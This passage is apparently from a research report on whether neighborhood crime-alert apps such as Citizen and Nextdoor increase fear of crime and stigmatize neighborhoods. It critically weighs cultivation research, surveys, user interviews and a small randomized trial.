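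His results also suggest that television may strengthen beliefs without changing them. Alerts might likewise make someone more certain that the neighborhood is dangerous without changing their estimate of the danger. A survey that measured only the estimate would miss the added certainty.

Availability does not imply that fear will rise in step with the number of alerts. A person who gets 400 alerts about car break-ins may stop noticing them, while another who gets 40, including one about a murder on her street, may think about that alert for years. The theory is little help in predicting how quickly people stop paying attention.

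Jealous thinks detailed alerts reduce fear. "The only thing that actually trumps general fear is specific information," he told Nextgov, because people then know when they need to worry and when they don't. As an investor he has an interest in this being true, but the argument is plausible. Someone who believes all of Baltimore is dangerous might be relieved to learn that most of the trouble is somewhere else. But this only works if people notice the quiet days. In the invented city, a user with a quarter-mile radius would have 339 quiet days a year and might well find that reassuring. A neighbor with a two-mile radius would have almost none, and the same app could frighten them.

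### How other people amplify an alert

Availability concerns one person's memory, but perceived risk can also change as news of a danger passes between people. Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts considered minor caused great alarm while more serious ones caused little. In their account, news of an event passes through "stations" such as reporters, officials and friends, each of whom can strengthen or weaken it. People act on the version that reaches them, and their actions can have further effects. For example, if customers avoid a street after a robbery, the empty shops may make it seem even more dangerous.

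Neighborhood-alert apps put several of these stations on one screen. Tamar Sarai, a reporter for Prism, downloaded Citizen at about 1:30 one morning in August 2020 after hearing gunshots nearby. The app correctly showed that someone had fired shots a block away. Under the alert, commenters were blaming "criminal thugs" and cuts to police overtime before anyone knew much about what had happened. Someone reading the whole screen could come away with a quite different impression from the one the alert alone gave.

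Comments add a second round of selection. Karen Datangel, a San Francisco user, told Prism that the car accidents, fires and break-ins in her neighborhood drew few comments, while violent incidents in other parts of the city drew many more. If that pattern is common, the app selects serious incidents and its users then comment most on the violent ones. Commenters may not live nearby. After a shootout near a playground in the South Bronx, Raveneau's husband noticed that many of the worst comments came from users outside New York.

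Stations can weaken a danger signal too. A neighbor might write that the "gunfire" was a truck backfiring, or the police might post that they had arrested someone. The framework allows for both amplification and weakening, but it is more useful for identifying where researchers should look than for predicting which effect an alert will have or how large it will be. To measure amplification, researchers would have to compare reactions to an incident reported on the app with reactions to a similar one that wasn't.

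### What television research found

George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed the cultivation hypothesis at the University of Pennsylvania, in a project that began in 1967. They were much more interested in how patterns across all of television might shape beliefs over many years than in the effect of any one program.

The researchers first measured what television showed. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reports that 64 percent of the major characters in prime-time dramas from 1969 to 1976 committed violence, suffered it or both. Official figures gave 0.32 violent crimes a year per 100 people. The researchers then asked people about the real world and checked whether heavy viewers gave answers closer to television's version than light viewers did. One question was whether about 1 person in 100 or about 10 in 100 were involved in violence in a given week, and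 the researchers counted 10 as the "television answer."

The supposedly realistic answer, 1 in 100 each week, was also rather high, since it implies about 52 cases of violence per 100 people over a year. The highest victimization figure in the report is 3.3 per 100. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because "some kind of violence" could include scuffles that crime surveys miss. Even so, the question could show only that heavy viewers chose the higher answer more often, not how far anyone's belief was from the truth.

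The link between viewing and belief is real but small. Morgan and Shanahan pooled the first two decades of studies and found an average correlation of .09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across 406 samples from studies up to about 2020, the average is .107, and it has hardly changed over the decades. In *Cultivation and social media*, Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023) combined 460 results from 66 samples of newer social media research and found a similar average of .123.

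A correlation of .10 explains about 1 percent of the variation in people's beliefs. If researchers split a sample in half by viewing and in half by belief, about 55 percent of the heavier viewers would be in the half whose beliefs are closer to what television portrays, compared with 45 percent of the lighter viewers. Gerbner and colleagues argue in Bryant and Zillmann's handbook that a difference this size can matter a great deal across a whole population, as in a close election. That is a fair point about elections, but it is no reason to expect a large change in any one viewer.

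These averages combine beliefs about crime with beliefs about other subjects, including gender roles and politics. The television studies with smaller samples tended to find larger effects, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Morgan worked with Gerbner on the original surveys, so the people who pooled the evidence were not neutral about the theory, although the critics' own reanalyses are a partial check on that.

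Hermann and colleagues found larger effects for particular kinds of content than for social media use in general, so crime alerts might have an above-average effect. But the effect might also be smaller, because an alert takes a few seconds to read, while the heavy viewers in the early surveys watched more than four hours of television a day.

### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner and colleagues noticed that television did not seem to affect every group in the same way, and they added two ideas to explain this. One is mainstreaming, which means that heavy viewers from different backgrounds hold more similar beliefs than light viewers from those backgrounds. The handbook chapter gives an example from American surveys in the 1980s that measured mistrust of other people. Among people who had not been to college, 53 percent of both light and heavy viewers scored high on mistrust. Among those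 with some college education, 28 percent of light viewers and 43 percent of heavy viewers did. The gap between the education groups was therefore 25 points for light viewers and 10 points for heavy viewers.

Resonance means that television has a stronger effect when it matches what people see around them. Gerbner and colleagues said that someone who lives with crime and also watches it every evening gets a "double-dose." They had no crime figures for their respondents' neighborhoods, so they used income as a rough substitute. Among low-income city residents, the correlation between viewing and fearful answers was .26, far above the usual level. It fell to .13 once they allowed for education, age and other differences. Among high-income city residents it fell to zero.

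Mainstreaming and resonance can explain opposite results. On the question about weekly violence, 84 percent of low-income respondents gave the higher answer whether they watched a little television or a lot. Gerbner and colleagues interpreted this as mainstreaming, since low-income people already held the view television presents and heavy viewing brought richer people up to it. They also acknowledged a simpler explanation, that a figure already at 84 percent has little room to rise. When low-income city residents showed an unusually strong link between viewing and their answers to a broader set of questions, they called it resonance. Mainstreaming and resonance might each be correct, but a theory that can explain both no link and a strong link among poorer people is hard to refute.

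Mainstreaming seems to apply poorly to local alerts. Television showed much the same programs to everyone, whereas an alert app shows each user a different place. In the invented example, the city resident gets ten times as many alerts as the suburban resident at the same risk, so heavy use might make their beliefs diverge. Citywide notifications would work more like television, because people in quiet and troubled districts receive the same ones.

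Resonance fits better, because an alert about a familiar corner can combine with what a person has already heard or seen there. Raveneau, for example, knew of a shooting on her usual route to the shops and began to rethink where she walked with her daughter. In a 1997 survey of 2,250 Florida residents, local television news was more strongly linked to fear than national news was, especially among people who lived in high-crime areas or had recently been victims. Those results are about crime news in general, but local alerts are closer to local news than to the dramas Gerbner studied.

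### The objections of Doob and Macdonald, Hirsch and Hughes

In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald raised the most important objection for alert apps. They surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy television viewers were more afraid, but the overall link disappeared once they accounted for neighborhood crime levels. People in high-crime areas watched more television and were also more fearful, perhaps with good reason, so television might not have caused their fear.

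Gerbner and colleagues replied that the link had not disappeared everywhere. It remained among Toronto residents in high-crime parts of the city, and they argued that resonance explained this. Their reply is reasonable, but it considerably narrows the theory, in this case from television's influence on a whole culture to its influence on people who already lived with crime.

Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch separately reanalyzed the American surveys that Gerbner's group had used. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) reports that the effects of television disappeared after controls for demographic differences. People with low incomes or little education watched more television and were also more mistrustful, which could produce the link without any influence from television. Hirsch also pointed out that people who watched no television were more fearful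 than light viewers, the reverse of what cultivation theory predicts.

Gerbner's group had checked for such differences, but often one at a time. Controlling for age alone, and then for income alone, can leave a link that controlling for both together would remove. The group accepted that one of its overall results, on feelings of alienation, seemed to vanish under simultaneous controls, but replied that an average of zero could hide a real effect in one subgroup. Among respondents with some college education, the correlation between viewing and alienation was .14 both before and after all the controls. For people with less education, it was close to zero.

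The study did find this correlation, but only by dividing the sample into subgroups after the full sample had failed to show the expected result. Anyone who checks enough subgroups is likely to find a correlation in one of them by chance. The finding would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted which subgroup would show it and then found the same result in a new survey.

Another difficulty is that fear may cause the viewing, since worried people may stay home and watch more television. Gerbner and colleagues had some evidence against this from a New Jersey school, where at least some heavy-viewing students became more apprehensive over the following year. Few other researchers questioned the same people twice. *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994), a review of the field's methods, includes this among several complaints. Researchers had always relied on people's own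 reports of how much they watched, and some defined heavy viewing as three hours a day while others used four. When one team compared viewing diaries with people's ratings of how often they watched each type of program, the two agreed poorly for everything except cartoons.

An app company could avoid part of this problem, because its records show which notifications it sent to each phone and when. The records would not show whether anyone read the notifications, but they would be much better than asking people to remember.

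The objection about neighborhood crime, however, is more serious for alerts than it was for television. Toronto residents could watch any amount of television in any neighborhood, but an app sends more alerts where there is more crime, so the users who get the most alerts will often live where there is most to fear. Comparing them with users in quieter areas would reveal very little about the effect of the alerts. A fair test would compare people in the same place who receive different numbers of alerts, ideally because researchers randomly assigned them different radius settings. Without random assignment, fear could still be what leads people to get more alerts, as when Sarai installed Citizen because she had just heard gunfire.

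### Crime in general and one's own risk

A person can believe that violence is common without expecting to become a victim. Cultivation researchers did not always separate these beliefs. *Violence Profile No. 11* lists a 1979 survey question about how many people in the United States are involved in violence each week, but its discussion of the results describes the same question as being about the respondent's own chances. The researchers combined this question with others about walking alone at night, whether crime was rising nationally and whether women were more likely to be victims. Answers to the combined questions were only weakly related, with an internal consistency of .34, when researchers usually look for about .70.

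When researchers separated the beliefs, television viewing seemed more closely linked to fear of distant places than to fear of people's own neighborhoods. In telephone interviews with 372 people across the United States, heavy viewers were more afraid of New York City than light viewers were, but no more afraid of their own city or neighborhood. In a survey of 192 students, heavier viewers were likewise more afraid of New York and downtown Chicago, but not of the area where they lived. People know their own neighborhoods from experience and don't learn about them from television drama. This may help explain why Doob and Macdonald, who asked about respondents' own neighborhoods, found no overall link in Toronto.

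People can also become more afraid without changing their estimate of the risk. Jamieson and Romer counted violent scenes in 475 hours of popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and compared the yearly changes with Gallup polls. In years when television was more violent than the trend, more people said they would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere within a mile of home, but they were no more likely to say that crime in their area had gone up. When the national crime rate rose, by contrast, people noticed more crime in their area, and that in turn predicted their fear.

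Comparing the same country across years avoids the objection that heavy and light television viewers are different kinds of people. But only 25 years had data on fear, and something else could have changed in the same years as television. Gallup asked whether crime had increased since the previous year, so the question could not detect a belief that crime was high but steady. It also didn't measure what people thought of their own chances of becoming a victim.

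Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama frightens people by drawing them into a story, without persuading them that their own streets have changed. A two-line alert has hardly any story, but it gives an address, so it may affect fear more like actual crime did, by first changing what people believe about their area. News broadcasts fall between drama and alerts. In *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, Romer, Jamieson and Aday (2003) used national surveys and a survey of over 2,300 Philadelphia residents, and found that people who watched more local news were more afraid regardless of the local crime rate. Videos on Citizen may affect fear in both ways, since they can show a frightening scene that happened nearby.

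Alerts might therefore change what people believe about their own neighborhoods, which television drama apparently failed to do. This may not change their beliefs about their own risk, because people can think there is a lot of crime nearby without thinking it will happen to them. Raveneau drew a similar distinction when she explained why the alerts had made her want to move. She thought that she and her husband were probably okay, but she wanted their daughter to grow up somewhere safer.

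## What studies of crime-alert apps have found

In surveys, people who use neighborhood-alert apps worry more about crime, or think there is more of it, than people who don't. But a randomized trial in New York found no significant effect from five days of crime alerts. Interviews with Citizen users help explain what people get from these apps and what makes them anxious. None of these studies compared AI-written alerts with human-written ones, and the surveys and interviews took place before Citizen's AI began sending first notifications without review.

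### Perceived crime among app users

*Crime in your area* (2023), by the University of Houston psychologist Adam Fetterman and colleagues, reported two surveys with 799 participants in total. The participants came from 43 states, according to Click2Houston's *How neighbor-sharing apps can skew your view, cause unnecessary worry* (2023). They said whether they used neighborhood apps and judged how much crime there was where they lived. Users perceived more local crime than non-users did, even after the researchers adjusted for actual crime rates. Fickman explains in the university's announcement, *Study Finds Neighborhood Apps Increase Perceptions of Crime Rates*, that participants' beliefs had some basis in reality, since people in places with more crime perceived more of it.

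Neither the paper's abstract nor the announcement includes the size of the difference, but the number of participants allows a rough estimate of its minimum. If each survey had about 400 participants, half of them users, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average) would just reach statistical significance. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen user would perceive more crime than a randomly chosen non-user about 56 percent of the time. The real difference may well have been larger.

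The paper's title calls users' perceptions "inaccurate," which is harder to establish. Suppose a user and a non-user live in places with the same crime rate, and the user thinks there is more crime than the non-user does. The user may be overestimating crime, or the non-user may be underestimating it. The crime rate may also cover too large an area. Adjusting for a citywide rate, for example, ignores differences between streets.

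Fetterman attributes the result to the availability heuristic. He told WUSA9, in *Study finds use of neighborhood apps impacts perception of community crime*, that apps amplify whatever gets the most attention, so users are more likely to see a post about a neighborhood troublemaker than one about a garage sale. This explanation is plausible, but comparing users with non-users can't test it. Fetterman also cautioned that the result was "a theoretical effect" that would not make every user scared.

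### How self-selection could produce the same result

People who already think crime is high may be more likely to install these apps. This self-selection can produce a large difference in perceived risk between users and non-users even if the app has no effect.

Suppose 1,000 people live in a town where everyone faces the same risk, and half of them think crime is high. A crime-alert app is released, and 60 percent of the people who think crime is high install it, compared with 40 percent of the others. The app changes nobody's mind. A survey would still find that 300 of the 500 users (60 percent) think crime is high, compared with 200 of the 500 non-users (40 percent). Adjusting for the actual crime rate would not change this gap, because everyone lives in the same town.

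Self-selection can also hide an effect. *Digital town square?* (2024) matched Nextdoor's neighborhoods to census data and found that people use the platform mainly in communities that are whiter, richer and more educated, with more homeowners. If those communities also have less crime, a national survey could find that Nextdoor users perceive no more crime than other people, even if the platform had made each of them more worried. Adjusting for crime rates, as Fetterman and colleagues did, helps with this problem but doesn't account for the personal reasons that lead only some neighbors to install an app.

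### A survey that weighted users to resemble non-users

Molinet (2023) tried to deal with self-selection more directly in *Exploring the Role of Online Neighborhood Networks on Collective Efficacy*, a criminology dissertation at Georgia State University. Molinet surveyed 1,324 American renters and homeowners in 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The invitation described a survey about neighborhoods, without mentioning apps, to avoid attracting mainly app enthusiasts.

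About 59 percent of the participants belonged to an online neighborhood network. Of these, 64 percent were on Nextdoor, 34 percent were in a private Facebook group for their neighborhood, and 23 percent were on Ring's Neighbors. Molinet did not count Citizen as such a network, although 6 percent of participants named it. Her results are therefore mostly about what neighbors post.

Molinet measured fear by asking people how concerned they were that six kinds of crime would happen in their neighborhood, on a scale from 1 ("not concerned at all") to 5 ("extremely concerned"). Users averaged 2.32 and non-users about 1.83 (calculated from her figures). The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for research on media and fear, but both averages are close to "slightly concerned."

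Molinet used inverse probability weights to make the groups more comparable. She estimated each person's chance of being a user from their age, gender, home ownership, years in the neighborhood, recent experience of crime and view of local disorder, such as public drinking and loud parties. She then gave more weight to people who were unusual for their group. For example, a user whose estimated chance was 25 percent would count as four people, while one whose chance was 80 percent would count as 1.25. After weighting, users and non-users looked similar on these characteristics.

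Users' fear scores were 27 percent higher than non-users' before weighting and 22 percent higher afterward, so the characteristics in the model explained less than a fifth of the gap. Adding news consumption, income, education and race changed the gap little further.

The percentages are easy to misread because they depend on how the researcher numbers the answers. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the unweighted averages would be 1.32 and 0.83, still about half a point apart, but users would appear 59 percent more afraid.

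Molinet concludes that joining a network "will lead individuals to report higher fear," but the survey can't establish this. Weighting can balance only what the researcher measured, and nobody had measured how worried these people were before they joined. The survey also had no police figures for their neighborhoods. Its question about whether people had reported a crime in the past six months misses victims who never went to the police.

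Perceived disorder is especially hard to adjust for. If people join a network because they see a lot of disorder, Molinet was right to adjust for it. But if the posts make people notice more disorder, the adjustment removes part of the effect she was trying to measure. Her estimate could therefore be too high because members were already worried before they joined, or too low because of this adjustment. A single survey can't show which problem matters more.

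### Reading, posting and trusting the neighbors

If posts about crime cause fear, people who read more of them should generally be more afraid. Molinet's comparisons among users only partly support this. The two-thirds who used the networks for crime information scored about 15 percent higher on fear than other users did, after she accounted for their neighborhoods and backgrounds. People who spent more time on the networks were slightly more afraid. However, the number of posts people read was not significantly related to fear.

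People who published more posts were more worried about crime. Writing about crime may make people dwell on it, but it seems at least as likely that worried people write more. The number of posts read is also a poor measure of exposure to news of crime, because it includes posts about lost cats and secondhand sofas as well as break-ins. Users averaged about 30 minutes a week on the networks, so many of them may have read very little about crime.

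A larger survey similarly found that Nextdoor users were more concerned about crime than other people. In *Nextdoor use and support for aggressive policing*, Hopp, Ferrucci and Reeves (2026) used 1,806 responses they had collected online in 2023. They asked people how often they read or posted on Nextdoor and how concerned they were about crime, on a seven-point scale. One question was about the chance that the participant or someone close to them would be the victim of a violent crime, according to The Denver Gazette's *Nextdoor app users more likely to support aggressive policing, study finds*.

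The researchers expected this to be most true of users who distrusted their neighbors, but they found it among those with high social trust. In CU Boulder's *Nextdoor labor* (2026), Hopp explains that people who trust their neighbors take the neighbors' reports of crime more seriously. That is plausible, but he offered the explanation after the original prediction had failed. It also doesn't rule out self-selection, because worried people may be more likely to ask their neighbors what is going on if they trust them.

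Axios' *Nextdoor fuels crime fears in neighborhoods, study finds* (2026) describes Nextdoor users' fears of crime as exaggerated, but asking people how concerned they are can't show that they are too concerned. The article does acknowledge later that the researchers could not tell whether Nextdoor had made people worried or worried people had joined Nextdoor.

### What Citizen users told interviewers

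Interviews can show how an app might affect its users, but they can't measure its average effect. For *Deceptive Design Patterns in Safety Technologies* (2023), Chordia, Tran and colleagues interviewed 15 Citizen users in and around Atlanta in 2021 and 2022. At the time, Citizen's software picked keywords out of radio traffic and an employee wrote the alert, so the interviews are about human-written alerts.

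The users valued learning right away what was happening near them. Three had received alerts about gunshots they could hear or incidents they could see from home, which they thought were too minor for the news. Another used the comments to follow the search for a missing friend and found them comforting. Several trusted Citizen more than local news because the information came from police radio without a reporter's slant. But the app was sometimes wrong, as when it reported a police drill as a shooting between two groups and alarmed the neighborhood.

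Users also found the alerts stressful. They received between 5 and 15 a day, and one man guessed that only about 1 in 20 was useful because he didn't care about anything more than half a mile away. The researchers' own test phones mostly showed incidents within about five miles, an area 100 times as large as the one he cared about. A woman who lived near a busy district said the constant notifications made her "super paranoid," but she kept the app because she felt it was the only way to control her safety.

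Almost all participants had started to avoid parts of the city. Some changed their route home at night, which may be only a small inconvenience. One woman no longer walked alone after 6 p.m., and another stopped going to an art walk. The two women's fear was dysfunctional if these changes made their lives worse. Other participants bought pepper spray, tasers or home security systems.

Chordia and colleagues also examined the app itself, recording their screens as they completed six tasks, from signing up to deleting an account. They found several features that could make the city seem more threatening:

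- The feed included incidents that posed little or no danger to the user, such as people stuck in an elevator, a brush fire that had been out for nine hours and a child missing from another state.
- Some alerts gave too little information to judge the danger. One said only that a man was threatening staff.
- Users who connected with friends received alerts about incidents near them. One researcher learned that a friend was 1.1 miles from a man with a gun, which may be true of many people in a large American city at any given time.
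- Users had to turn on alerts before they could see their notification feed, so they couldn't simply check it when they wanted to.

The alerts about friends could worry people who were nowhere near an incident. One participant hid her location because news of incidents near her was upsetting a friend.

Citizen also sold a subscription called Citizen Protect, which let users contact employees who could monitor their surroundings and call for help. The app advertised it twice during sign-up, once with a "Skip" button that the researchers found hard to see, and a button for it floated over the alerts and videos on every screen. Chordia and colleagues argue that this helped the company turn anxiety into purchases, but none of the 15 users they interviewed had tried Protect. Riddell (2023), in *Intersecting Positionalities and the Unexpected Uses of Digital Crime and Safety Tracking*, also found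 no subscribers among the people she asked in Brooklyn, where the service cost $19.99 a month.

Riddell, an anthropologist, spent eight months of 2022 in two gentrifying neighborhoods and interviewed over 70 people. She found that Citizen made its users feel safer but also more anxious. A user may feel better prepared because she would hear about a shooting immediately, but more anxious because she spends the evening waiting to hear about one.

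Both groups of participants were unusual. Chordia and colleagues recruited 11 of their first 12 interviewees through Nextdoor, so most of their 15 participants already used another app where people discuss local crime. Riddell worked mainly with younger artists and activists, most of them critical of the police. Neither study included a comparison group to show how people's fears changed without Citizen. This matters especially in Atlanta, where homicides rose by 54 percent between 2019 and 2021. Some participants might have become more careful even without the app.

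### A randomized trial in New York

Random assignment avoids self-selection because chance decides who receives the alerts. For *Alerted and Anxious?*, a psychology dissertation at the City University of New York, Benjamin (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults in the city to receive one of two kinds of alerts for five days. One group received alerts about crimes such as burglaries, shootings and assaults, and the other received neutral alerts about community events, animal sightings and public transit. Since both groups' phones buzzed, any difference between them should come from the alerts' content.

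Benjamin tested four predictions. Compared with neutral alerts, crime alerts would:

- increase people's perceived threat of becoming a victim
- increase their general anxiety
- increase their safety self-efficacy, or confidence that they could keep themselves safe
- decrease their sense of collective efficacy, or belief that neighbors would work together to deal with problems.

The second and third predictions resemble what Riddell heard in Brooklyn. None of the four effects was statistically significant, so the trial did not support critics' claim that alerts frighten people or companies' claim that alerts empower them.

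### What the trial could have missed

A result that isn't significant may mean that the alerts had no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. The usual way to judge this is to work out how large an effect would have to be for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the groups were equal and Benjamin measured each person once, the smallest such difference, in standard deviations, would be

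$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{80}} \approx 0.44$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With a difference of 0.44, the average person in the crime-alert group would feel more threatened than about 67 percent of the people in the neutral group. It would be a substantial change for five days of text on a phone.

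The table shows how well the same trial would detect other effects, and how many people a trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting each.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detection with 160 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | about 3,140 |
| 0.2 | 24% | about 790 |
| 0.3 | 47% | about 350 |
| 0.44 | 80% | about 160 |
| 0.5 | 89% | about 130 |

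The average correlation of about .10 in cultivation research corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. If crime alerts had an effect of that size, a trial like Benjamin's would fail to detect it roughly three times out of four.

The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Benjamin's design involved asking people repeatedly during the five days, and averaging each person's answers removes some of the noise from passing moods. If a person's answers on different days had a correlation of .6, for example, five answers each would reduce the detectable difference from 0.44 to about 0.37. Even a hundred answers each would reduce it only to about 0.34, because the remaining noise comes from lasting differences between people. Recruiting more people or adjusting for how anxious each person was at the start would reduce it further, while missed answers and dropouts would increase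 it.

If alerts make people feel surrounded by crime only after several days, averaging in the first day's answers would also dilute the effect. Even five days may be too short for the effect to appear. The Atlanta users had typically had Citizen for several months, and some described decisions that people don't make in a week, such as where to buy a house. Many users may also go a long time before receiving an alert that really frightens them, such as one about a killing on their own block.

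The trial was also limited because New Yorkers already hear a lot about crime. Someone in the neutral group could still watch the local news, talk to a neighbor about a robbery or receive real alerts from Citizen. The trial therefore measured the effect of additional crime alerts on people already used to them. The effect might be greater in a small town where residents rarely hear about crime and an AI scanner app is new.

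### Why the average may hide different reactions

Benjamin also found that having been a victim, views of the neighborhood and exposure to crime news all strongly predicted how people responded. She suggests that a person's circumstances may matter more than the content of the alerts.

This was an exploratory analysis, so the findings need testing in a new sample. The comparison also puts the alerts at a slight disadvantage, because they had only five days to make a difference, while a person's experience of crime may go back decades. Moreover, a characteristic can predict how anxious people feel during a trial without changing how the alerts affect them. For example, former victims might be more anxious than other people in both the crime and neutral groups. To show that alerts affect victims more, a researcher would have to find a larger difference between the two groups among victims than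 among everyone else. That would be very hard to detect with 160 participants, of whom probably only a minority were victims.

Some evidence that people react differently to crime alerts comes from college campuses, where American law requires officials to warn people about certain crimes. For *Warning*, Hasinoff and Krueger (2020) surveyed 157 students and staff on a shared Denver campus about these human-written messages. Some seemed to pay little attention, while others appeared to overreact. If alerts make some people more afraid and leave others bored or reassured, the average effect could be close to zero even though some people are badly affected.

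The Denver participants were volunteers, some of whom took part for extra course credit, so the survey can't show how common each reaction is. They also received far fewer alerts than Citizen users do. In the two years before the survey, the campus sent text messages about 17 incidents, six of which involved a possible crime. People may react differently to a message every few months than to 15 a day.

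The device may also matter. Hasinoff and Krueger cite a study by Xie and Newhagen that found people were more anxious about crime notifications they received on phones than on laptops or desktop computers. The comparison doesn't show how anxious people would have been without notifications, because everyone in it received them. Still, the finding is a reason for caution when applying research on television or websites to phone alerts.

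### How the surveys and the trial fit together

The surveys and the trial could both be right, although they seem to disagree. In Molinet's survey, users and non-users differed by about half a standard deviation. If a few days of crime alerts caused a difference that large, Benjamin's trial would have had about a 90 percent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore reasonably good evidence against a large and immediate effect, at least in New York.

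The five-day trial's null result is much weaker evidence against a small or gradual effect. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 difference in fear between users and non-users came from worried people joining the networks, and 0.2 came from years of reading posts. Surveys would keep finding that users are more afraid, but a five-day trial would usually find no effect. The same results could occur if the apps had no effect and self-selection explained the whole difference. Nextdoor posts might also affect people in ways that brief alerts don't, because they include neighbors' names and arguments.

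The surveys support the claim that app users worry more about crime than non-users, on average, and perceive more of it at the same recorded crime rate. They don't show how much of this difference existed before people joined. To find out, researchers could survey people before they install an app and again months later, and compare them with similar people who never install one. A long randomized trial would be more convincing, because people who choose to install an app may do so just as their worries are growing.

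The claim that these apps make people more afraid is plausible but unproven. Some users say the apps had this effect on them, and people such as the woman who stopped walking in the evening are probably good judges of what changed in their own lives. The evidence is too weak to show how many users are like her, or whether AI-written alerts would make such reactions more common.

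## How alerts mark neighborhoods and people as dangerous

Neighborhood stigma is a bad reputation that outsiders extend from a place to the people who live there. An accurate belief that a place has a lot of crime becomes stigma only when people react more strongly than conditions justify, or distrust someone because of their address. No study found so far isolates the effect of AI-written alerts on a neighborhood's reputation, so the evidence comes from places whose reputations formed in other ways.

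### From mapped incidents to a reputation

Suppose an app shows eight incidents in a month around one shopping street. A user across town sees the eight pins but not the thousands of people who shopped there without trouble. She starts to think of the street as a bad area and tells a colleague. The colleague has never opened the app but now eats dinner somewhere else. If enough people avoid the street, restaurants close earlier, landlords put off repairs and home buyers offer less. The decline then makes the street's reputation worse, as in the social amplification of risk that Kasperson and colleagues described.

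This process can stop at any step. Regular customers know the street and may ignore its reputation, and most users probably forget most alerts. Some of the Atlanta users whom Chordia and colleagues interviewed avoided parts of the city, but nobody measured whether businesses there lost money. A false alert could also start the process. KBIA reported that in December 2025, police in Marion County, Ohio, warned residents about a CrimeRadar "shots fired" alert that had proved unfounded. People can keep calling a street dangerous long after the alert has left the map and they have forgotten why they thought so.

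### Race and perceived crime

The same number of incidents may damage one neighborhood's reputation more than another's. *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?* (2001) tested whether people perceive more crime where more of their neighbors are Black, even at the same crime rate. Quillian and Pager matched surveys of residents in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore with census data and police records. In Chicago and Seattle, they mainly measured the percentage of the population who were Black men and boys aged 12 to 29, because they expected this group to trigger stereotypes about crime most strongly.

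The Chicago analysis used 2,796 heads of households interviewed in 1978. Before adjustment for crime, an increase of one standard deviation in the percentage of young Black men went with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in perceived crime. After Quillian and Pager adjusted for recorded crime, residents' reports of victimization and neighborhood income, the figure was still 0.23. The equivalent figure for recorded crime was only 0.09. Trained raters had also scored some blocks for broken windows and litter, and adding those scores made almost no difference.

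In Seattle, 4,494 residents answered one question about whether their neighborhood was safe from crime. Among White residents, each extra percentage point of young Black men in the neighborhood raised the odds of a less favorable answer by about 11 percent (calculated from the published coefficient). Among Black residents, the link was close to zero. Recorded crime mattered slightly more than racial composition in Seattle. In Chicago, the link with racial composition was about as strong among Black residents as among White residents.

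These comparisons depend on how well the researchers measured crime. Recorded crime is incomplete, and the Chicago victimization rates came from an average of only 26 people per census tract. If neighborhoods with more Black residents had more crime than either measure captured, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of that difference to race. *In the eye of the beholder* describes an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see identical neighborhoods with White residents, Black residents or both. They then rated housing costs, upkeep, safety, future house values and schools. White viewers gave lower ratings on four of the five when the residents were Black, and those who endorsed negative stereotypes were more likely to do so.

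Other researchers have argued that White people avoid Black neighborhoods because of crime and run-down housing, not race. Richard Taub and colleagues, who ran the Chicago survey, found that racial prejudice did not predict White residents' intentions to move once they accounted for perceived crime and deterioration. But perceived crime predicted those intentions better than recorded crime did. Quillian and Pager reply that if race affects how much crime people perceive, adjusting for perceived crime hides part of the effect of race. For example, a family can sincerely say it moved because of crime, even though it would have perceived less crime on an otherwise identical street with White residents.

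### What cameras recorded and what residents saw

Disorder, such as litter, graffiti and public drinking, is easier to observe than crime. In *Seeing Disorder*, Sampson and Raudenbush (2004) compared the disorder Chicago residents perceived with what cameras recorded. Their later summary, *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (2005), describes the method. In 1995, interviewers asked 3,585 residents how big a problem disorder was where they lived. Observers drove slowly through nearly 500 small areas, each with about 1,300 residents, filming both sides of the street.

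Sampson and Raudenbush found that residents perceived more disorder where more of their neighbors were Black or Latino, or where more families were poor. On its own, observed disorder accounted for 73 percent of the differences between neighborhoods in perceived disorder. When the researchers also included each area's racial makeup and poverty rate, the link between observed physical disorder and perceived disorder disappeared, and the link for social disorder, such as public drinking, fell by half.

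Black residents perceived less disorder than White residents of the same area, but people in every group, including Black residents, perceived more disorder as the Black share of the population rose. Sampson and Raudenbush think nearly everyone probably absorbs the same cultural stereotype and uses it to fill in what they can't see. Personal hostility toward Black people would not easily explain the pattern.

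Residents might instead know things the cameras missed, especially since filming took place only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. To check, the researchers used a 2002 survey of 725 community leaders who worked in these neighborhoods but lived elsewhere. The leaders perceived more disorder where more residents were Black, even after the researchers adjusted for the video evidence and the residents' views. This makes inside knowledge a less likely explanation, although some neighborhoods had probably changed in the seven years between the surveys.

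Like the leaders, app users often judge places where they don't live. Laboratory studies that Quillian and Pager cite also found that people notice and remember information more readily when it fits a stereotype. Readers might therefore see eight alerts in a White suburb as a bad month, but see eight in a Black neighborhood as proof of what they already believed. Nobody has tested this with alerts, but researchers could do so cheaply by showing people the same map with different place names.

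### How a place's reputation affects its residents

In a 2015 field experiment, the sociologist Max Besbris and colleagues tested whether people treat strangers worse for living in a disadvantaged neighborhood. They advertised used iPhones on a classified-ads website and randomly varied the seller's stated neighborhood. Ads from disadvantaged neighborhoods drew significantly fewer replies than ads from advantaged ones, and the gap was larger where most residents were Black.

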